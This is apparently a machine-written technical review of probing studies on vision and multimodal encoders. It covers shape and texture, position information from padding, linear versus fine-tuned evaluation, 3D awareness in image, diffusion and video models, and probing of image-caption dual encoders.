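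Networks trained on ordinary photographs can retain information about a property without basing their answers on it. When an image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, ImageNet-trained convolutional networks tend to classify it by texture. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports results from linear probes trained to identify the shape and texture in such images. Probes on AlexNet's convolutional layers identified shape with 77.9% accuracy and texture with 65.6%. In ResNet-50, just before the final pooling step, accuracy was 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Accuracy on shape fell through AlexNet's last few layers, so the layers that turn features into a class seem to discard some of the shape information.

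These probes predicted one shape label per image. *Shape or Texture* (2021) argues that such predictions cannot show whether the network also encodes which pixels belong to the object.

### Position in convolutional networks

A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in an image, so it was unclear whether it could represent where anything is. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) tested this in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* They trained a probe, a single convolutional layer with 3-by-3 filters, to output a map that changes steadily from one side of the image to the other. The correct map was the same for every image, whatever the picture showed. The probe's score was the rank correlation between the predicted and correct maps, where 1 is perfect.

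On natural photographs, the correlation between predicted and true left-to-right position was 0.01 for a probe on raw pixels, 0.74 for one on VGG16 and 0.93 for one on ResNet-152. The scores were even higher on plain white images (0.87 for VGG16 and 0.99 for ResNet-152), so the probes can't have depended on regularities such as sky being at the top. Within VGG16, the correlation rose from 0.10 at the first of five blocks to 0.61 at the fourth and 0.66 at the fifth. The last two blocks have the same number of channels, so the final rise isn't due to a wider input. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), a follow-up, also found more position information in deeper layers.

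Islam and colleagues traced the position information to zero-padding, the border of zeros that lets a filter operate at the edge of an image. Without padding, VGG16's correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.38. Some of that fall could have another cause, because VGG16 was trained with padding and removing it disturbs all the features. A second test avoided this problem by adding a border of zeros to the probe on raw pixels, which raised its correlation from 0.01 to 0.27. A border twice as wide raised it to 0.40. Padding therefore supplies some position information without any trained network, so an untrained VGG16 would be a fairer baseline than raw pixels.

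Transformers don't need this route, because they receive each patch's position explicitly. The trend with depth may also be different. *Training-free Cross-domain Few-shot Segmentation via Robust Semantic Representation and Matching* (2026) found that position-sensitive channels account for less of the variation in deeper layers of DINOv3, a recent image-only transformer, although they still affect the final output. The paper measured variance rather than a probe's accuracy, so position could remain fully decodable even as its share of the variation shrinks.

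### Encoders trained with and without text

Li, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Localization vs. Semantics*, compared encoders that had learned from text as well as images with encoders that had learned from images alone. They tested three of the first kind:

- CLIP learned to match 400 million images with their captions.
- OFA learned to produce answers to many visual and language tasks as sequences of tokens.
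- FLAVA combined caption matching with filling in masked parts of images and texts.

The two image-only encoders, MAE and MoCo v3, were trained only on ImageNet. MAE learns to reconstruct the missing pixels of an image with most of its patches hidden, and MoCo v3 learns to match two crops of the same image. CLIP and MoCo v3 are contrastive models, which learn to distinguish matching pairs from mismatched ones.

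Two of the five probing tasks tested naming. The researchers gave the probe the true box around an object and averaged the features inside it. A linear classifier then predicted the object's name from 151 categories or its attributes from a list of 620 covering color, material, shape, size, texture, action and state. In the other three tasks, the probe also had to locate things, by drawing boxes around objects, outlining each object, or marking the pixels of 40 kinds of object part, such as heads and tails.

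To keep the number of patches the same, Li and colleagues made all images 224 pixels square and, where possible, used encoders of the same size with 16-pixel patches.

| Encoder | Training data | Names | Attributes | Boxes | Outlines | Parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFA | Images and text | 57.13 | 61.67 | 25.04 | 19.38 | 33.11 |
| FLAVA | Images and text | 54.29 | 61.51 | 21.06 | 17.20 | 34.77 |
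| CLIP | Images and text | 51.54 | 61.15 | 19.55 | 15.56 | 40.61 |
| MAE | Images | 49.52 | 52.59 | 25.29 | 22.05 | 42.30 |
| MoCo v3 | Images | 47.81 | 54.44 | 20.31 | 16.96 | 40.11 |

The scores for names are accuracies. Attributes, boxes and outlines are scored by mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when a model ranks its correct predictions above its wrong ones. Parts are scored by mean intersection over union (mIoU), the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover, averaged over categories.

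The three encoders trained with text (CLIP, OFA and FLAVA) beat the two image-only encoders (MAE and MoCo v3) at predicting object names and attributes. Their lead on attributes was larger for actions than for textures, perhaps because recognizing an action takes more context. Li and colleagues also conclude that image-only encoders are better at locating things, but this holds mainly for MAE. MoCo v3 did worse than OFA and FLAVA on boxes and outlines, and slightly worse than CLIP on parts.

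### Separate scores for naming and locating

A segmentation score measures naming and locating together, because an outline counts as correct only if its category is also correct. Li and colleagues scored the two separately. For naming, they listed the categories that appeared anywhere in the predicted map and compared this list with the true one using the F1 score, which is high only if the list has few wrong categories and few missing ones. For locating, they merged all categories into one and checked only whether the probe had separated objects from background, so a perfectly outlined shark fin labelled as a reptile's foot would lose nothing.

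On the COCO photographs, which usually contain several objects, CLIP was best at naming objects (68.24, against 46.85 for MAE) and worst at locating them (13.25, against 20.69 for MAE). This contrast was weaker for object parts, which were tested on photographs that usually show one main object. MAE was still the best at locating parts, but OFA was worse at naming them than either image-only encoder, and CLIP was slightly better at locating them than MoCo v3.

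### Other explanations for the difference

CLIP was trained on about 300 times as many images as MAE, so its advantage on names and attributes might come from more data rather than from text. For attributes, the other text-trained encoders are evidence against this. OFA was trained on 20 million image-text pairs, FLAVA on 70 million and CLIP on 400 million, yet their attribute scores were within about half a point of each other. The kind of data could still matter, since ImageNet photographs tend to show a single object. OFA's training was also more direct, because it included detecting objects and describing regions of images. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they could not match the encoders on training data, architecture or training objective.

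CLIP's lead on object names does not hold against a larger version of MAE, which scored slightly higher, at 51.91. On attributes, the larger MAE scored 53.38, still almost 8 points below CLIP.

The fixed input size of 224 pixels was also further from some encoders' training resolution than from others'. The large version of OFA, trained on images 480 pixels wide, scored 52.33 on names, almost 5 points below the smaller version, which was trained on images 384 pixels wide. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to this difference in resolution.

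The most serious problem is that the tasks used different kinds of probe. The tasks of predicting names and attributes used linear probes. Those of predicting boxes and outlines used the head of a full object detector, trained for 120,000 steps, and the parts task used a small transformer. Such heads can compute much of the answer themselves. The naming and locating tasks therefore also differed in whether their probes were linear, which makes an unusually large difference for MAE.

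### Why linear-probe and fine-tuned rankings differ

Fine-tuning, unlike probing, continues to train the whole encoder on the new task. The table compares the two on ImageNet for several ways of pretraining the same kind of transformer. The linear-probe results come from *Stare at What You See* (2022), and the fine-tuned results come from *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which introduced MAE.

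| Pretraining | Linear probe | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| MoCo v3 | 76.7% | 83.2% |
| MAE | 68.0% | 83.6% |
| BEiT | 56.7% | 83.2% |
| None | | 82.3% |

MAE is more than 8 points behind MoCo v3 on the linear probe but slightly ahead after fine-tuning. To find where the order changes, Kaiming He and colleagues tuned only the last part of a larger MAE encoder. Its accuracy was 73.5% with a linear probe, 79.1% after they tuned half of the last block and 81.0% after they tuned the whole block. MoCo v3 was ahead on the linear probe but behind once one or more blocks were tuned. *Contrastive Masked Autoencoders are Stronger Vision Learners* (2022) found the same reversal for another masked model, which led MoCo v3 by 3.8 points once one block was tuned.

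MAE's representations contain information about the class that needs little further processing, but a weighted sum cannot use it directly. This resembles the exclusive-or example, in which one extra product made the answer linearly decodable. The result is also ambiguous in the same way, because a tuned block learns from more than a million labelled images and may compute part of the answer itself.

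MAE's training task helps explain the poor linear score. The encoder passes its output to a decoder that reconstructs pixels, and if the decoder is small, the encoder's last layers have to do part of that work. Enlarging the decoder from one block to eight raised the linear score from 65.5% to 73.5%, but the fine-tuned score only from 84.8% to 84.9%. Fine-tuning can adapt those last layers to the new task, while a linear probe uses their output unchanged.

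Fine-tuned accuracy is a poor measure of what the frozen features contained. The same transformer reached 82.3% with no pretraining, so the four methods in the table differ from it by at most 1.3 points. Fine-tuning can also destroy information. When Li and colleagues probed an MAE encoder after fine-tuning it on ImageNet, its score on outlines fell from 22.05 to 17.74 and its score on names from 49.52 to 45.16, while its score on attributes rose slightly. Hermann and Lampinen's networks similarly lost information about unneeded properties.

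In the comparison between CLIP and MAE, linear probes on names and attributes may therefore have understated what MAE represents. Testing that would require nonlinear probes for the naming tasks or linear probes for the locating tasks.

### Linear probes for location in newer encoders

*DINOv3* (2025), which introduced the encoder of that name, reports linear probes for both kinds of task, though on newer encoders. For location, a single linear classifier assigns each patch of an ADE20k image one of 150 categories. Two of the encoders the paper compares, SigLIP 2 and PEcore, learned from image-text pairs. Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained PEcore contrastively, much like CLIP, in *Perception Encoder*.

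| Encoder | Training data | ImageNet classes (accuracy) | ADE20k regions (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Images | 88.4 | 55.9 |
| DINOv2 | Images | 87.3 | 49.5 |
| Web-DINO | Images | 85.9 | 42.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | Images and text | 89.1 | 42.7 |
| PEcore | Images and text | 89.3 | 38.9 |

The text-trained encoders' lead in naming has almost disappeared. DINOv3 is less than a point behind them on ImageNet, and it beats SigLIP 2 by 79.0% to 78.6% on ObjectNet, a set of deliberately difficult photographs. Scale probably helped. DINOv3 has 7 billion parameters, several times as many as either text-trained encoder, and *UltraBench 2* (2026) reports that its training set has 1.689 billion images. An encoder can evidently get a high naming score without training on text, but these results don't show whether it needs more parameters to do so.

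The encoders still differ in how well they locate objects, and neither nonlinear heads nor the amount of training data can explain the difference. DINOv2 scored almost 7 points higher on ADE20k than SigLIP 2, which is about the same size, even though DINOv2 learned from 145 million images and SigLIP 2 from 10 billion image-text pairs. However, training only on images isn't enough to produce this advantage. Web-DINO has 7 billion parameters and was trained without text, but it only ties with SigLIP 2.

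An experiment on DINOv3 suggests that the training objective for individual patches matters more. During long training runs, the patch vectors of large models tend to become less useful for locating things. The developers countered this with Gram anchoring, which keeps the pattern of similarities between an image's patches close to the pattern in an earlier version of the model. In the best setting, it raised the ADE20k score from 50.3 to 55.7, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 88.2% to 88.0%. Neither version was trained with text, so this is better evidence about the cause than comparing encoders that differ in many ways.

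### The best layer depends on the property

The ADE20k scores above all come from each encoder's last layer, which puts PEcore at a disadvantage. Bolya and colleagues tested the layers of PEcore, DINOv2 and AIMv2, an encoder trained to predict both pixels and text, one by one. They used nonlinear heads, including an object detector and a language model. On object detection, PEcore's best intermediate layer was about as good as DINOv2's best, but its last layer was much worse.

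This happens because PEcore's training optimizes only a single vector for the whole image, which the model compares with the caption, so the last layers can discard local detail to build that vector. Bolya and colleagues tracked this across a series of smaller encoders trained on the same 2.3 billion image-text pairs. Changes to the training procedure raised the best layer's detection score by almost 10 points over a standard CLIP procedure. The last layer's score stopped improving after the first change, and in the final version the best layer was six layers from the end.

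The best layer also varied between language tasks. With a language model attached to PEcore, features from layer 47 scored 65.9 on questions about documents and charts, while features from layer 50, the last, scored 56.6. Captioning, which is closer to the original training task, was slightly better with features from layer 50.

Much of PEcore's weakness in locating things therefore lies in its output rather than in the encoder as a whole. Bolya and colleagues retrained it to carry its useful intermediate features through to the last layer, with added guidance from the segmentation model SAM 2. According to *DINOv3*, the resulting encoder scored 49.3 on ADE20k with a linear probe, about level with DINOv2 and more than 10 points above PEcore. Some of the gain must be due to SAM 2, so the gain doesn't measure exactly how much PEcore already represented. The results still weaken any general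 claim that text-trained encoders lack information about location. This includes the version made by Li and colleagues, who took one set of features from each encoder instead of searching its layers.

Odonnat and colleagues placed linear probes inside transformer blocks and found that they usually did best in the feedforward step, which expands each vector to more dimensions, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result. Probes on the expanded vector were the most accurate for 64.8% of the 270 combinations of encoder and dataset. Probing the expanded vector in the last block, without any search, achieved 42% of the gain available from searching every position in every block. Searching all the blocks but probing only their outputs achieved 32%.

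The gain from searching was largest for images unlike those in the encoder's training data. For a DINOv2 encoder, it was 0.1 points on photographs of flowers, where accuracy was already 99.6%, and 8.4 points on Quickdraw, a collection of rough sketches. Across datasets, the gain had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the average error at the last layer. Harder datasets leave more room for improvement, which may account for part of this. But that wouldn't explain why the best layer also moved earlier as the researchers added more blur, noise or other damage to the test images.

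These results cover only classification, and none of the 15 encoders was a contrastive image-text model like CLIP. Results can differ for other properties. *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination* (2026) found that a linear regression predicted depth better from later layers of DINOv3 than from earlier ones.

Odonnat and colleagues also probed an encoder before and after fine-tuning it on a dataset unlike its training data. Probe accuracy peaked at an intermediate layer before fine-tuning, but afterwards it rose all the way to the last layer, as it had in Alain and Bengio's ResNet-50.

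## Depth, surfaces and viewpoint in image, diffusion and video models

A photograph doesn't record distances, but shading, shadows and perspective give clues to them. Researchers have tested whether models trained only on flat images or video use these clues to represent three-dimensional structure. They often call this "3D awareness", but they measure it with two tests that require different things of a model's features.

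### Trained heads and feature matching

One test trains a per-patch probe, or head, to predict depth or surface direction. Depth is a point's distance from the camera. Surface direction is perpendicular to the surface, so a floor points up and a wall points sideways. A high score requires only that the model's features contain this information in a form the probe can use.

The other test involves no training. Researchers take two pictures of the same object or room from different positions and match each patch in one picture to the patch in the other with the most similar vector. They then use the known geometry to check whether the matched patches show the same physical point. A model scores high only if a point's vector stays similar as the camera moves and differs from the vectors of other points.

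To see how the tests can disagree, suppose that each patch vector has two parts. Part s identifies the point on the surface, and part v depends on the view. Take a point p in one image and two candidates in the other: p′, which is the same point, and q, which is a different one. The squared distances are

d²(p, p′) = |v_p − v_p′|²

d²(p, q) = |s_p − s_q|² + |v_p − v_q|²

Matching a point across two views succeeds only if d²(p, p′), the squared distance between its features in those views, is smaller than the distance to any other candidate point. A large change in v, the part of the features that depends on viewpoint, can therefore make matching fail, whereas a trained head can learn to ignore whichever part it doesn't need. Depth and surface direction both belong in v when they are measured relative to the camera. A model that represents them strongly may therefore match views worse, while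 a model that only recognizes "the tip of the left ear" may match well without representing depth at all.

*SeeSE3* (2026) points out that a high-capacity trained decoder may show that features contain geometric information, but not that this information organizes the features.

### Depth and surface direction in image models

In *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) ran both tests on 26 public checkpoints (saved versions of trained models). They trained heads on photographs of indoor rooms from NYUv2 and photographs of objects in varied poses and surroundings from NAVI.

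The head was a nonlinear convolutional network that combined features from several layers, because El Banani and colleagues saw no reason to expect a model to encode depth linearly or in a single layer. For rooms, the head predicted absolute distance. Heads trained to predict absolute distance for objects learned little more than the object's average distance, so the researchers rescaled each object's depth to run from 0 at its nearest point to 1 at its farthest.

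The models in the table are transformers of about the same size, except for MiDaS, which is a larger transformer, and Stable Diffusion, which has a different design and is larger still. A depth prediction counts as correct if it is within a factor of 1.25 of the true value, and a direction prediction if it is within 11.25 degrees.

| Model | Trained for | Depth, rooms | Depth, objects | Direction, rooms | Direction, objects |
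|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Self-supervision | 93.4% | 68.8% | 62.0% | 47.6% |
| DeiT III | Classification | 86.9% | 59.7% | 39.6% | 26.9% |
| iBOT | Self-supervision | 83.9% | 57.1% | 52.6% | 40.7% |
| Stable Diffusion | Image generation | 82.6% | 51.9% | 58.3% | 40.3% |
| MiDaS | Depth estimation | 78.7% | 58.5% | 49.6% | 39.9% |
| SAM | Segmentation | 75.6% | 49.3% | 46.4% | 36.7% |
| MAE | Self-supervision | 67.9% | 36.3% | 44.6% | 30.3% |
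| SigLIP | Matching captions | 63.8% | 36.5% | 30.7% | 21.5% |
| CLIP | Matching captions | 52.1% | 25.0% | 28.9% | 17.0% |

DINOv2 was best on every measure. Its developers used NYUv2, among other datasets, to select its training images, which may have helped it on rooms, but it led on objects too. El Banani and colleagues' description of Stable Diffusion as a close second is right for surface direction in rooms and nearly right for objects, but on depth Stable Diffusion was behind both DeiT III and iBOT.

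CLIP's low scores seem to come from combining its training objective with a transformer, though El Banani and colleagues could not narrow the cause down further. A CLIP model trained on LAION scored just 52.5% on depth in rooms, and replacing its transformer with a convolutional network called ConvNeXt raised this to 78.1%. But among models trained for classification, ConvNeXt did worse than the transformer (80.2% against 86.9%). The training images aren't the main cause, since Stable Diffusion also learned from LAION. The last layers may discard local detail, as happened in PEcore, but that can't be the only cause because the head could use intermediate layers.

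There was no comparison with untrained networks, so the lowest scores are hard to interpret. The depth maps from CLIP and MAE were blurry and seemed to reflect rough rules such as "floor pixels are close", which a head can learn from the dataset. *RePT* (2026) includes a useful control, a head that receives the same features for every image and so can learn only such rules.

### Matching as the viewpoint changes

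For the matching test, El Banani and colleagues kept the 1,000 most distinctive matches in each pair of images. They scored each candidate match by

r = 1 − D(p, q₀) / D(p, q₁)

where D is the cosine distance between vectors, q₀ is the closest patch to p in the other image, and q₁ is the second closest. The score is high when the best match is much closer than the runner-up. They repeated the test at four depths of each model. This table gives the percentage of correct matches on NAVI objects at whichever depth had the highest average.

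| Model | 0–30° | 30–60° | 60–90° | 90–120° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 90.6 | 69.3 | 45.9 | 32.0 |
| DeiT III | 91.5 | 62.8 | 34.3 | 22.0 |
| Stable Diffusion | 91.2 | 58.9 | 25.7 | 11.1 |
| MAE | 76.9 | 43.1 | 20.3 | 11.1 |
| CLIP | 42.3 | 26.2 | 16.2 | 10.7 |

Wider angles are harder for any method because the two images share less visible surface, but accuracy fell more for some models than for others. DINOv2, DeiT III and Stable Diffusion were almost equal at small angles, while at the widest DINOv2 found almost three times as many correct matches as Stable Diffusion. The best layer also depended on the angle. Three quarters of the way through DINOv2, 94.4% of matches were correct at small angles and 20.5% at the widest. The last layer was a few points less accurate at small angles and more than 11 points more accurate at the widest.

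On indoor scenes, Stable Diffusion got 66.4% correct when the view changed by less than 15 degrees, compared with 47.1% for DINOv2. When the view changed by more than 60 degrees, no checkpoint got more than 14.3% correct.

When two pictures showed chairs from different sides, Stable Diffusion confused one leg with another and one seat corner with another. El Banani and colleagues suspect from these errors that its vectors combine the type of part with its place in the picture, as in "the chair leg on the right". Such vectors would produce a wrong match once the camera moved far enough for a different leg to be on the right.

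Across all the checkpoints, scores on depth and surface direction correlated strongly with each other (coefficients above 0.82), but much less with scores on matching across wide changes in viewing angle. El Banani and colleagues concluded that the models represent visible surfaces, but that these representations are not consistent in three dimensions.

Later tests without trained heads partly support the earlier findings. Lilova and Bibo (2025), in *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, used labelled views of objects to segment new views, and found that DINO-based encoders stayed competitive when the viewing angle changed greatly. Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian (2026), in *PoseBench*, tested whether a model's vectors for pictures of an object become less similar as the object turns. On real photographs, a DINOv3 model with 21 million parameters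 beat a DINOv2 model with 1.1 billion. Because this test rewards vectors that change with rotation and matching rewards vectors that don't, a good score on one doesn't guarantee a good score on the other.

### Depth inside an image generator

Stable Diffusion, a latent diffusion model, starts from random noise in a compressed form of the image, called the latent, and removes the noise step by step. A separate decoder then turns the latent into pixels. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) tested whether an early version of the model, trained without depth data, represents the depth of a scene while it is still generating the picture.

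Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 images in 15 steps each and kept 617 after removing unsuitable ones. They labeled the images with existing models, using MiDaS to estimate relative depth and TRACER to mark the main foreground object. They then trained a separate linear probe for each self-attention layer at each step, using 246 images for training and 371 for testing.

They scored the foreground masks with the Dice coefficient, 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|), which is 1 if masks A and B are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. At the last step, the probes on the layers in the second half of the network averaged 0.85, while the best probe on a randomized network reached 0.30. The average depth error was 0.47, compared with at least 0.95 for the randomized network. Linear probes could therefore decode both the foreground and depth, and the network's architecture alone doesn't explain these results.

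Most of the probes' improvement came in the first five steps. At step 5, the foreground score was already 0.84 and the depth error 0.53. A probe on the separate image decoder had a foreground score of only 0.15 and a depth error of 0.96 at the same step, so the information was not yet linearly decodable there. The probes could outline the main object from the second step, when the decoded image would look mostly like noise to a person. MiDaS could not estimate depth from the decoded images until about step 11.

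This early signal is not very surprising, because the labels describe the finished picture and predicting the noise in a latent amounts to estimating the clean latent underneath. MiDaS was also working on noisy images, which are unlike the photographs it was trained on. Still, the result shows that the model determines the layout of a scene early.

Chen and colleagues then tried to move the foreground object by editing the activations. They shifted the object's mask by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically in a 512-pixel image. During the first five steps, they adjusted the activations until the frozen probe predicted the shifted mask, then let generation continue with the same prompt and starting noise. The object usually moved. Across 1,855 edits, the median overlap between the shifted mask and the object was 0.69 in the new pictures, compared with 0.46 in the originals. Edits at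 later steps could not move the object effectively.

Editing depth in the first three steps had a similar effect, with a median error of 0.63 against the shifted depth map, compared with 1.02 for the original picture. In a few further examples, the researchers copied an object's depth into another part of the scene, and a second object appeared there, which became blurred or smaller when they made it more distant. These edits are good evidence that the activations affect the layout. However, Chen and colleagues compared them with no edit rather than with equally large edits in unrelated directions, so the results don't show how specific the effect is to the directions the probes found.

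### Viewing direction and simpler cues

A probe for three-dimensional structure may rely on simple measurements of the image, such as the length of a shadow. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (Ding, 2026) tested this with rendered scenes of a red and a blue sphere. The camera moved around the spheres, but its aim and zoom changed so that their centers always fell on the same two pixels. Linear probes on eight models predicted the viewing direction from a single image. For comparison, a small neural network predicted it from measurements of the spheres' outlines and shadows.

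Within the range of camera positions used for training, the small network was as accurate as the probes. Well outside that range, its average error rose to 63 degrees, compared with 90 for guessing. The probes on seven of the models had errors of 6 to 8 degrees, and those on the eighth, Stable Diffusion 3, had an error of 22.

CLIP was among the seven, so its poor depth maps don't mean it has no information about three-dimensional structure. But the scenes were very simple, and Ding used a larger CLIP model than the one in the table above.

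Ding also edited the internal representation of viewing direction in PixArt-α, an image generator. The edit changed the objects but did not turn the view, even though a probe could easily decode the viewing direction. So Chen and colleagues' success in moving objects doesn't extend to every spatial property that a probe can find in a generator.

### Global geometry in video models

A video from a moving camera shows the same scene from many positions, so a model trained on video has more opportunity to learn how views fit together. In *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to reconstruct a scene from a model's frozen features for four frames. For each visible point, the probe predicted the depth in the frame where the point appeared and the position in a coordinate system fixed to the first frame. It also predicted how the camera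 had moved.

The probe was a four-block transformer that exchanged information within and between frames, followed by three output heads. The videos came from CO3Dv2, in which a camera circles an object, and DL3DV, which contains large, cluttered scenes. The labels came from VGGT, a 3D reconstruction model, which processed all the frames rather than just four.

The table gives the main results. Lower is better for points and depth, but higher is better for the camera score, which is 1 for perfect predictions. Predictions with errors above 30 degrees add nothing to the camera score.

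| Model | Type | Points, objects | Points, scenes | Depth, scenes | Camera, scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAN2.1-14B | Video generator | 0.284 | 1.051 | 0.323 | 0.660 |
| Open-Sora2.0 | Video generator | 0.391 | 1.306 | 0.445 | 0.607 |
| Fast3R | 3D reconstruction | 0.262 | 1.379 | 0.514 | 0.637 |
| Aether | Video generator tuned on 3D tasks | 0.501 | 1.566 | 0.574 | 0.527 |
| V-JEPA | Video encoder | 0.439 | 1.576 | 0.613 | 0.558 |
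| CogVideoX | Video generator | 0.485 | 1.748 | 0.608 | 0.486 |
| DINOv2 | Image encoder | 0.559 | 2.814 | 0.534 | 0.245 |

WAN2.1-14B beat Fast3R on scenes, although Fast3R was trained to predict 3D points. Fast3R led on objects, but its training data included CO3D. Older video generators did no better than V-JEPA overall, so generating video is not enough to produce good scores. Model size had mixed effects. The 14-billion-parameter version of WAN2.1 had 23% lower point error than the 1.3-billion-parameter version, but it was also trained on additional high-quality data. A larger CogVideoX was slightly worse than a smaller one.

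DINOv2 predicted depth in scenes better than V-JEPA, CogVideoX and Aether, but its point error was by far the highest. Huang and colleagues conclude that combining information over time is critical to global geometry. However, their comparison partly guarantees DINOv2's high point error, because the model processes each frame separately. Its features can't encode where a point lies relative to another frame's camera, so the probe has to infer this.

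The probe's capacity also affects the gaps between models. When Huang and colleagues halved the probe's width, the four models they retested kept the same ranking on scenes, but WAN2.1-14B's point error went from 24% below Fast3R's to 15% below. The video generators' best features came from middle layers with a little noise added to the input, and features from other layers or noise levels were considerably worse.

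### Why matching and probing disagree

Huang and colleagues also matched points between frames by finding the most similar vectors. Video generators that were better at this matching also had lower point errors, but this relationship did not hold across different types of model. DINOv2 and V-JEPA matched points well but were much worse than the best generators at global geometry. DINOv2 matched points better than V-JEPA but had the largest point error of any model.

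Huang and colleagues suggest two reasons, which they did not test separately. They add random noise to a diffusion model's input to extract its features, so the same physical point can get different vectors in different frames. Features from video models may also encode local motion, which varies from frame to frame. In the notation above, both effects would add to v and make matching harder without preventing a trained probe from using s.

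Both tests are widely accepted measures of 3D awareness, but they can't be used interchangeably to rank models. The matching test measures whether a model recognizes the same point from another position. The video probe tests whether a small network can use the features to work out where points and cameras are. DINOv2 recognizes points well, which helps with reconstruction, but its features don't indicate how the cameras relate to one another.

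### Surface direction in a shared reference frame

Segre, Hirschorn and Avidan (2025), in *Multi-View Foundation Models*, combined the two demands in one task. Their probe received several views of a NAVI object and had to predict surface directions relative to the first camera, rather than to each picture's own camera. If n is a surface's direction relative to its own camera, its direction in the shared frame is

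n_shared = R n

where R is the rotation between the two cameras. The probe therefore needs information about the surface and about how the camera turned.

With a small DINOv2 model, 15.6% of predicted directions were within 11.25 degrees of the correct one, and the root-mean-square error was 56 degrees. El Banani and colleagues, using a larger DINOv2 and a different probe, had found corresponding values of 47.6% and 25 degrees on NAVI when each picture kept its own reference frame. The experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap suggests that relating the views accounts for most of the difficulty.

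Segre and colleagues then added layers to DINOv2 that let patches in different views attend to one another, and trained the model to match points across views. The average matching error in indoor scenes fell from 0.103 to 0.025. The share of surface directions predicted correctly rose to 25.1%, and the error in predicted direction fell to 32 degrees.

Part of the improvement in surface direction may come from the camera positions, which the adapted model received as input and which determine R. A version without camera positions matched points almost as well, with an error of 0.026, but the reported results for surface direction do not include it. Most of the improvement in matching came from fine-tuning DINOv2 on single images, which reduced the error to 0.035 before the model could combine views.

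## Links between words and image regions in fused models

A model that takes in a picture and a caption may represent both well without connecting the phrase "the red car" to the part of the picture that shows the car. In 2020, two groups adapted probing methods from language research to image-text models, partly to look for such connections.

### Designing a task for pairs of images and captions

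*Probing Multimodal Embeddings for Linguistic Properties* (Dahlgren Lindström, Bensch and colleagues, 2020) sets out four requirements for a multimodal probing task. The task should be a well-defined classification problem on the combined representation, show whether the model integrates image and text, give results that are easy to interpret, and run on standard datasets or data derived from them.

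Integration is the hardest of these to test, because a probe can often succeed using the image or the caption alone. One solution is to have the probe predict a property that depends on both, such as the number of distinct things that appear in a photograph and its caption together. If both include a cat, it should be counted only once, so adding the two counts would give the wrong answer. The probe also needs information about which things overlap. Another solution is to create an inconsistency, such as changing "cat" to "dog" in the caption, and test whether a probe can detect it.

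Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues also suggest that if a probe can predict the caption's length, the model is poorly integrated, because a well-integrated model would blur the line between caption and image. This doesn't seem right, since a model could keep track of a sentence's length and still match every word to the correct region.

### Captions and images encoded separately

The researchers probed VSE++, VSE-C and HAL, dual encoders trained on COCO photographs and captions. They probed the caption vector and the image vector separately, the average of the two, and the two joined end to end. For comparison, they also probed BERT and GPT-2, language models trained without images.

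They used three tasks:

- **Object category:** name the kind of object in the picture, out of 80. They used only pictures with one kind of object.
- **Number of objects:** choose one of six ranges, from 0–5 to 30 or more.
- **Altered caption:** decide whether someone has replaced the main word of the caption. In one caption about a young man with an umbrella, "man" became "mime". The researchers generated ten altered versions of each caption and kept the one that BERT rated most plausible.

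The table gives the accuracy of linear probes, in percent.

| Input to the probe | Object category | Number of objects | Altered caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (majority baseline) | | 60.5 | 50.2 |
| VSE++, image | 76.8 | 61.3 | 50.6 |
| VSE++, caption | 86.3 | 61.0 | 71.0 |
| VSE++, joined | 90.1 | 64.1 | 71.3 |
| HAL, image | 73.0 | 63.3 | 51.0 |
| HAL, caption | 64.8 | 61.1 | 73.7 |
| HAL, joined | 84.9 | 64.8 | 73.0 |
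| BERT, caption | 36.5 | 59.9 | 76.8 |
| GPT-2, caption | 13.7 | 58.5 | 71.8 |

Joining the two vectors made object categories easier to decode in all three dual encoders. The gain over the better single vector was 3.8 points for VSE++, 7.4 for VSE-C and 11.9 for HAL, so the two vectors contain partly different information about the object. The gain doesn't show that the models had combined any of this information, because the researchers joined the vectors themselves.

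The probes were much less successful at counting. The best probe scored 68.3%, less than 8 points above the majority baseline, and joining the vectors added only 1 to 3 points. These small gains are uncertain because the 5,000 test pairs use only 1,000 different images. The task also has no single right answer, since, as Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues point out, a photograph of dozens of sheep also shows one herd.

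### Why the image did not help with altered captions

Adding the image hardly helped the probes detect altered captions. The largest gain was 1.3 points, for VSE-C with a multilayer probe. A multilayer probe on BERT, which had no access to the images, scored 81.6%, higher than the probes on any dual encoder. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues conclude that many of the alterations can be detected from the wording alone, and that the images don't make up for the dual encoders' weaker handling of language. They note that BERT's result is somewhat circular, because BERT was also used to help choose the altered captions.

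The linear probes had a further handicap. Given a caption vector t and an image vector i, a linear probe on the joined vectors computes

w · t + v · i + b

so the caption adds the same amount to the score whatever the picture shows. Consider two captions, one about a man and one about a dog, and two matching pictures. Two of the four combinations match and two don't, which is the exclusive-or problem again, and no weighted sum can get all four right. Averaging the vectors doesn't help, because the result is still a sum. The dual encoders themselves compare a caption with an image by multiplying corresponding elements of the two vectors. If the probe had received those products as input, a linear probe could have used a mismatch between them.

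So the linear probes' failure to benefit from the image is weak evidence about the models. The multilayer probes are better evidence because they could have learned to make the comparison, though only from the training examples.

Small differences on this task are also hard to trust, because a multilayer probe on HAL's image vectors scored 53.3% even though the image alone can't show whether someone has altered its caption.

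### The gap between BERT's two scores

The choice of probe mattered much more for BERT and GPT-2 than for VSE++. On object categories, BERT's captions scored 36.5% with a linear probe and 87.8% with a multilayer probe that had 256 hidden units. The scores were 13.7% and 81.1% for GPT-2, and 86.3% and 86.2% for VSE++.

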